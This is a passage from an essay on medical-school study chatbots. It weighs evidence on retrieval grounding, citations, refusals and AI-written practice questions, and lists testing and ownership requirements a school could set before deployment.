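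But students who use ChatGPT often don't necessarily use it to prepare for examinations. *Patterns of ChatGPT Use and Attitudes Toward AI in Medical Education* surveyed 612 medical students and found that 59% used ChatGPT at least several times a week, but only 34% used it to prepare for examinations. A student who revises from a question bank could end up worse off if the school's recommendation leads them to switch to a bot. This premise therefore supports offering a bot to students who already revise with a chatbot, and is much weaker for everyone else. A school could estimate its own s with a short survey before launch.

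Grounding also reduces invented content. Giving models the German cancer guideline cut the share of answers with hallucinated content from 42% to 4%. But the questions came from that same guideline, and more of GPT-4o's answers contained factual errors when the Yale team's pipeline searched much larger collections. A school can't tell where its own corpus lies between these results until it knows how many of its students' questions the corpus can answer.

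A bot that links its claims to a lecture slide also lets students check them in seconds. Dermatology physicians using CORA usually kept their own correct answer when they judged that no cited passage supported CORA's wrong one. However, links help only students who open them. If students opened one link in five and spotted half of the errors in the claims they checked, they would catch 10% of all errors. Those two rates are hypothetical because nobody seems to have measured them for a course bot.

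A course bot can decline a question when the slides don't contain the answer, whereas a general chatbot has no fixed set of sources to limit what it answers. But Joren and colleagues found that a model may still answer when the retrieved passages are on topic without containing the answer, so a narrow corpus isn't enough to produce refusals. Developers have to build them in, and the school has to test them with questions the slides can't answer.

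The main argument for treating revision differently from clinical use is that errors made in revision can be caught at several points before they reach a patient. A student who learns a wrong dose may go on to face a practice question with an expert answer key, the exam and years of supervised training, whereas a doctor who gets the same dose from a clinical search tool may prescribe it within the hour.

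These later checks have gaps. A question bank corrects only the facts it tests, and an outdated answer key can reinforce an outdated dose. Supervisors see what a trainee does, so it is hard for them to notice a question the trainee never learned to ask. Supervision also offers less protection if the supervisor consults a similar tool, since even physicians with 20 hours of AI training reasoned worse when GPT-4o's advice contained errors. The premise still holds for most facts on a licensing exam, but only if the answer key does not come from the bot.

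### The argument against them

Strong models may gain nothing from retrieval. GPT-5.4 lost accuracy with both of the Yale team's pipelines, so a school could pay for retrieval and get slightly less accurate answers. The strongest counterargument is that those test questions seldom covered the material schools most want retrieval for, such as local protocols and new guidance. In the German test, giving GPT-5 the guideline also sharply cut its hallucinated content, though it barely raised its accuracy.

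That reply assumes that the school's bot runs on a model as strong as the one on the student's phone. If the school picks a cheaper, weaker model, the fair comparison is between that model with slides and a stronger one without them, and the slides may not make up for the difference between the models.

Citations can also mislead. Most physicians who started with the right answer abandoned it when a cited passage seemed to support CORA's wrong one. A defender can reply that ordinary chatbots now search the web and cite pages too, so they have the same fault with worse sources. Developers can reduce the problem by adding a second search for better evidence, which more than doubled Claude Opus 5's share of fully supported claims in the Johns Hopkins tests, but such fixes don't help when the slide itself is out of date.

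The most worrying objection is that novices miss errors and may trust an answer more because it has a source. Students in Teng and colleagues' trial usually chose the wrong option when a misleading AI explanation promoted it. In AAMC's article on school-built tools, a student at the University of California, San Francisco praises Curate because the school has vetted its sources. That trust is reasonable, but it could easily extend to statements in its answers that the sources don't support.

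Defenders reply that students would miss the same errors in a plain chatbot, which probably makes more of them, and that the trials planted errors far more often than a working bot makes them. There is also some evidence that students are wary. *Navigating the digital transformation of healthcare learning through generative AI*, an editorial by Schlegel, Woodham and colleagues (2026), describes a survey at Peking Union Medical College. Students there gave some of their highest ratings to faculty review of AI and virtual-reality content before use (4.52 out of 5) and their lowest to trusting AI recommendations for real patients (3.11).

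These replies only partly answer the objection. Survey opinions are weak evidence of how students behave when they are tired, and the claim that the unsourced bot probably makes more errors is a guess until someone compares the two. If students catch far fewer of the sourced bot's errors, its advantage could disappear.

A student who leaves for ChatGPT after a narrowly scoped bot refuses a question is no worse off than if the school had never built the bot, even though users of NeuroBot TA complained about its limits more than anything else. The exception is a student who assumes that a topic missing from the bot is also missing from the exam. An American student whose school teaches little about a topic on the USMLE content outline could make that mistake, so a refusal should point students to a textbook or the outline.

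No published trial appears to show a benefit for licensing exams, and evidence from related studies is mixed. Schlegel and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of twelve randomised trials of clinical skills training, in which language models did no better than traditional instruction. *AI Chatbots in Medical Education* (2025), a preprint of a small trial by Ng and colleagues, reports that students preferred a chatbot without retrieval to conventional materials for ease of use and satisfaction, but that it didn't significantly improve their scores. The review by Lai and colleagues found an average gain from tutors based on language models, but with very low certainty.

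A defender can fairly reply that a safety claim requires only that the bot do no more harm than the alternative, and that schools recommend textbooks without running trials of them. But unlike a textbook, a bot can finish a practice problem for the student. In the Turkish mathematics trial, pupils who used an ordinary chatbot did better in practice but worse on the later test, and checking the bot's answers would not have revealed this. The missing trial therefore matters a good deal if students use the bot in place of practice questions, and much less if they use it after answering them.

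### How the risk differs by use

Most of these objections depend on how the student uses the bot and whether anything independent can catch a mistake, so the claim is easier to defend for some uses than for others.

| Use | What can catch a wrong answer | Worst likely result | Acceptably safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a question that has an expert key | The key and its published explanation | A wrong reason for the right option | Yes, once the student has answered |
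| Answering an open question | Only the student's own checking | A wrong or missing fact, learned as true | Yes for concepts; for doses and thresholds, only with the source open |
| Writing new practice questions | Nothing, unless a teacher checks the key | A wrong fact, rehearsed several times | Not without expert review |
| Course logistics | The official timetable | A missed session or deadline | Yes, with a link to the timetable |

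When a student asks why option C is right, the bot starts from an answer an expert has already chosen. It can still invent a mechanism, as in the earlier example of N-acetylcysteine, but it is unlikely to teach the student the wrong treatment. The student also still gets retrieval practice if they choose an option before asking.

The weak point is an outdated answer key, because a model told that "the correct answer is C" will tend to write a fluent defence of C, even when C is the old two-drug regimen for gonorrhoea. A sensible safeguard would be to have the bot answer the question before it sees the key, then report any disagreement. This adds a second call to the model and some false alarms.

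Open questions have no answer options to guide the model. Xie and colleagues cite a study in which language models' scores fell by an average of 39% when researchers tested the same knowledge with free-response instead of multiple-choice questions. Human examinees' scores fell much less. Stricter marking may explain some of the models' drop, but the drop also fits the evidence that open answers leave things out.

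The consequences of an error vary a lot within this category. If a bot gives a slightly muddled account of how the kidney handles sodium, the student will probably sort it out from the next lecture or diagram. A wrong dose is harder to catch because the student can't check it by reasoning. Mustafa (2026), in *A Generational Approach to Neurology Education*, recommends treating AI as a supervised practice partner rather than an authority, with students checking its output against peer-reviewed or institutional sources. For open questions, that would mean students let the bot explain freely but open the cited page for any number they intend to memorise.

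Answering questions about course logistics is the easiest use to defend. Xie and colleagues cite a study in which a custom chatbot helped international medical students find and understand logistical information better than a standard e-learning platform did. NeuroBot's users also asked about logistics. A wrong exam date could still make a student miss the exam, so the bot should link to the official page and its maintainers must delete last year's timetable from the corpus.

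### AI-written practice questions

A wrong answer key is worse than a wrong explanation because a student who knows the right answer is marked wrong. If a bot writes a question from an old slide, the key might be "ceftriaxone 250 mg plus azithromycin". A student who correctly picks 500 mg of ceftriaxone alone is told this is wrong, studies the explanation and tries to remember the old regimen. The recall that makes practice questions effective then reinforces the error. A bot that both writes the question and marks the answer will also make the same mistake twice, so the student loses the independent check that other kinds of revision provide.

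How often this happens is hard to estimate. Kıyak, Kaya and Emekli (2026), in *Validity of AI-generated multiple-choice questions in medical education*, reviewed 71 studies from 24 countries and found error rates from below 1% to 45%. The range is so wide that the studies probably differed in their models, topics and definitions of an error. Not every error is a wrong answer key. A student who does 40 questions a day for a month completes 1,200. If 1% had wrong keys, the student would rehearse 12 false facts, and at 10%, 120.

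The typical question in that review looked reasonable on the usual statistics. About two thirds of test-takers answered it correctly, and stronger candidates did better on it than weaker ones. Some studies reported that AI made question writing up to 31 times faster. But most studies had experts judge the questions instead of testing them on learners, and the reviewers conclude that the evidence doesn't yet support unsupervised use in high-stakes exams.

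Learners' answers can reveal faults that readers miss. *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine* (2026) compared 30 questions that ChatGPT-5.1 drafted and educators edited with 30 on matching topics that educators wrote themselves. The 73 doctors who answered all 60 while preparing for a national examination in Singapore didn't know which questions ChatGPT had drafted.

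| Measure | AI-drafted, educator-edited | Educator-written |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 30 | 19.1 | 21.1 |
| Average discrimination | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Questions with negative discrimination | 6 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Reliability (0 to 1) | 0.38 | 0.60 |

Discrimination here is the correlation between getting one question right and the score on the rest. A negative value means that weaker candidates did better on the question than stronger ones, often because the question is ambiguous or the key is wrong. The gonorrhoea question above would produce this pattern, because the best students would choose the current regimen and lose the mark. The doctors rated the two sets about equally for clarity, difficulty and relevance, so they didn't notice the difference.

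The reliability figures measure how consistently the questions rank candidates. By the standard Spearman–Brown formula, a test with a reliability of 0.38 from 30 questions would need about 73 similar questions to reach 0.60:

30 × (0.60 × 0.62) / (0.38 × 0.40) ≈ 73

Ranking students matters for an examination but much less for revision, where a student mainly needs the answer key and explanation to be right. The study is also too small to show that AI drafting caused the faulty questions, since each set had only 30 questions and one had three more negative values than the other. It does show that faulty questions can remain after one round of expert editing, as they did in both sets.

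*Psychometric Performance and Student Perceptions of AI- versus Human-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* reports a larger trial that found a smaller gap. In it, 258 first-year students took one of two randomly assigned versions of a 112-question mock examination. ChatGPT wrote one version and Gemini checked it, while senior medical students wrote the other. The first-year students found the two versions about equally clear, relevant and useful. The human-written questions had slightly better discrimination, as did those in a neurophysiology comparison that *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology* cites.

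Each AI question took 4.2 minutes on average, compared with 19.6 minutes for a human one. The researchers call this a 5.6-fold gain, but those averages give a ratio of about 4.7. At that speed, a teacher could spend ten minutes checking each AI question's answer key and still finish sooner than a human writer. However, the human writers were students, and approval from first-year students doesn't establish that the answer keys were correct.

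A second AI used as the checker, as in this trial, probably catches only some of the problems. Schlegel and colleagues describe a study in which Claude, Gemini and Llama reviewed 85 questions from an internal medicine course. Claude and Gemini agreed almost perfectly with experts on objective technical flaws, such as negatively worded questions. All three models agreed with the experts only weakly to moderately on whether a question matched its learning outcome. The researchers recommend AI screening followed by expert judgment.

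NBME, which co-sponsors the USMLE and develops its questions, is researching the use of AI for "starter drafts", according to its *2025/2026 Annual Transparency Report* (2026). Physicians and other health professionals on its committees then rewrite and vet the drafts before the usual quality checks. Heather McNaw, who co-chairs a USMLE committee, finds that the drafts speed up the early work, but that questions with several layers of decision-making are easier to write from scratch. Those are the questions students preparing for Step 2 CK most need, so they are a poor choice for unsupervised generation.

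A course bot could follow the same division. Teachers would approve each generated question and its key before students saw it, and the software would record the answers. Any question that the strongest students kept getting "wrong" would go back to a teacher. The bot could still quiz students on the spot with open prompts, such as "explain why azithromycin is no longer in the regimen", and then show the slide instead of an AI-written key.

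### What a school could require before deployment

Official guidance supports testing but leaves the details to schools. One of the seven principles in AAMC's *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* is to evaluate tools frequently where people will use them. AAMC's *Monitor and Evaluate* says a single assessment isn't enough. It recommends that schools define measures of success before launch, name the people who will collect and review the data, and hold reviews monthly at first and then quarterly. AAMC's *IACAI AI Integration Framework* (2026), written by an international committee that AAMC convened, advises schools to judge a tool's accuracy, bias, privacy and cost before adopting it and its effect on learning afterwards. It also calls for critical review of AI-written assessment questions.

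Current practice seems to fall short of this. Faculty in AAMC's article on school-built tools look at some usage data and individual students' comments, which are overwhelmingly positive. Such comments can't reveal errors that students didn't notice.

The AAMC suggests matching the effort to the risk, with informal reviews for occasional low-stakes tools and documented reviews, performance thresholds and escalation procedures for tools that affect assessment or clinical education. By that standard, a timetable bot needs very little review, but a bot that explains treatments or writes questions needs the more formal process, which could include the requirements below.

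For a fair comparison, the school would run the same model with and without retrieval from its own material, on questions that students typed, including some that the material can't answer. It should also test the chatbot that most students use, since that is the most relevant alternative. Clinicians would mark the answers without knowing which system produced them.

The school should count how many answers retrieval corrects and how many it makes wrong, as well as comparing total scores. Suppose retrieval corrects 12 of 200 answers and makes 6 correct answers wrong. The score rises by three percentage points, but if retrieval made no real difference, a split at least this uneven would turn up about one time in four. The school would learn more from reading those 18 answers than from the average score, because six new errors about drug doses could matter more than twelve corrections in anatomy.

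**Checks at each stage.** A total score can't show where an answer went wrong, so the school needs a separate check for each stage.

| Stage | Check | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | A current document contains the answer | Add, replace or date the document |
| Search | The fetched passages contain every fact needed | Change how the software cuts, labels or ranks passages |
| Answer | The passages support every claim | Change the instructions or the model |
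| Citation | Each link leads to the passage that supports its sentence | Show the supporting lines next to the claim |
| Refusal | The bot declines when the corpus has no answer | Add a check for sufficient context |
| Correctness | A clinician agrees with the answer, whatever the slides contain | Correct the slide |

The last row needs a person who knows current medicine. Automated tools can help with most of the others, but a teacher should check a sample of their results.

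A study bot needs retesting after every change to its model or corpus. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on models that another company maintains and may update without notice. A school can stay on one model version where the provider allows it, and run a standard set of perhaps 100 questions every week to detect unannounced changes. AAMC's quarterly reviews would be too slow for this. The school also needs to rerun the whole set whenever the corpus changes, because a new lecture can push an older passage out of the top results for an unrelated question.

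Each answer should have a button for reporting errors that sends the question, the answer and the passages to a teacher. Unlike a textbook, a bot has a log of who received a wrong answer, so the school can send those students a correction. The log also shows what each student doesn't know, so the people who grade students shouldn't have access to it. Data privacy is another of AAMC's principles.

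The reports could supply entries for a hazard log like the NHS one. An entry might read: "An old slide gives 250 mg of ceftriaxone. A student may lose a mark or use that dose on the wards. The slide now links to the current CDC page. An infectious disease lecturer reviews it every six months."

A study bot needs a **named owner**. Victoria Yaneva, NBME's director of data science, notes that an AI system can't be held accountable for its mistakes, so a person has to be. The owner would approve changes to the corpus, schedule retests, and follow both clinical guidelines and the examination so that the corpus stays current. In June 2026, for instance, the USMLE programme announced more nutrition content in all three Steps. It is also surveying what practising physicians do, which may later change the content outline. The owner also needs the authority to switch the bot off, even in the week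 before an examination, when use is highest and a wrong answer would reach the most students.
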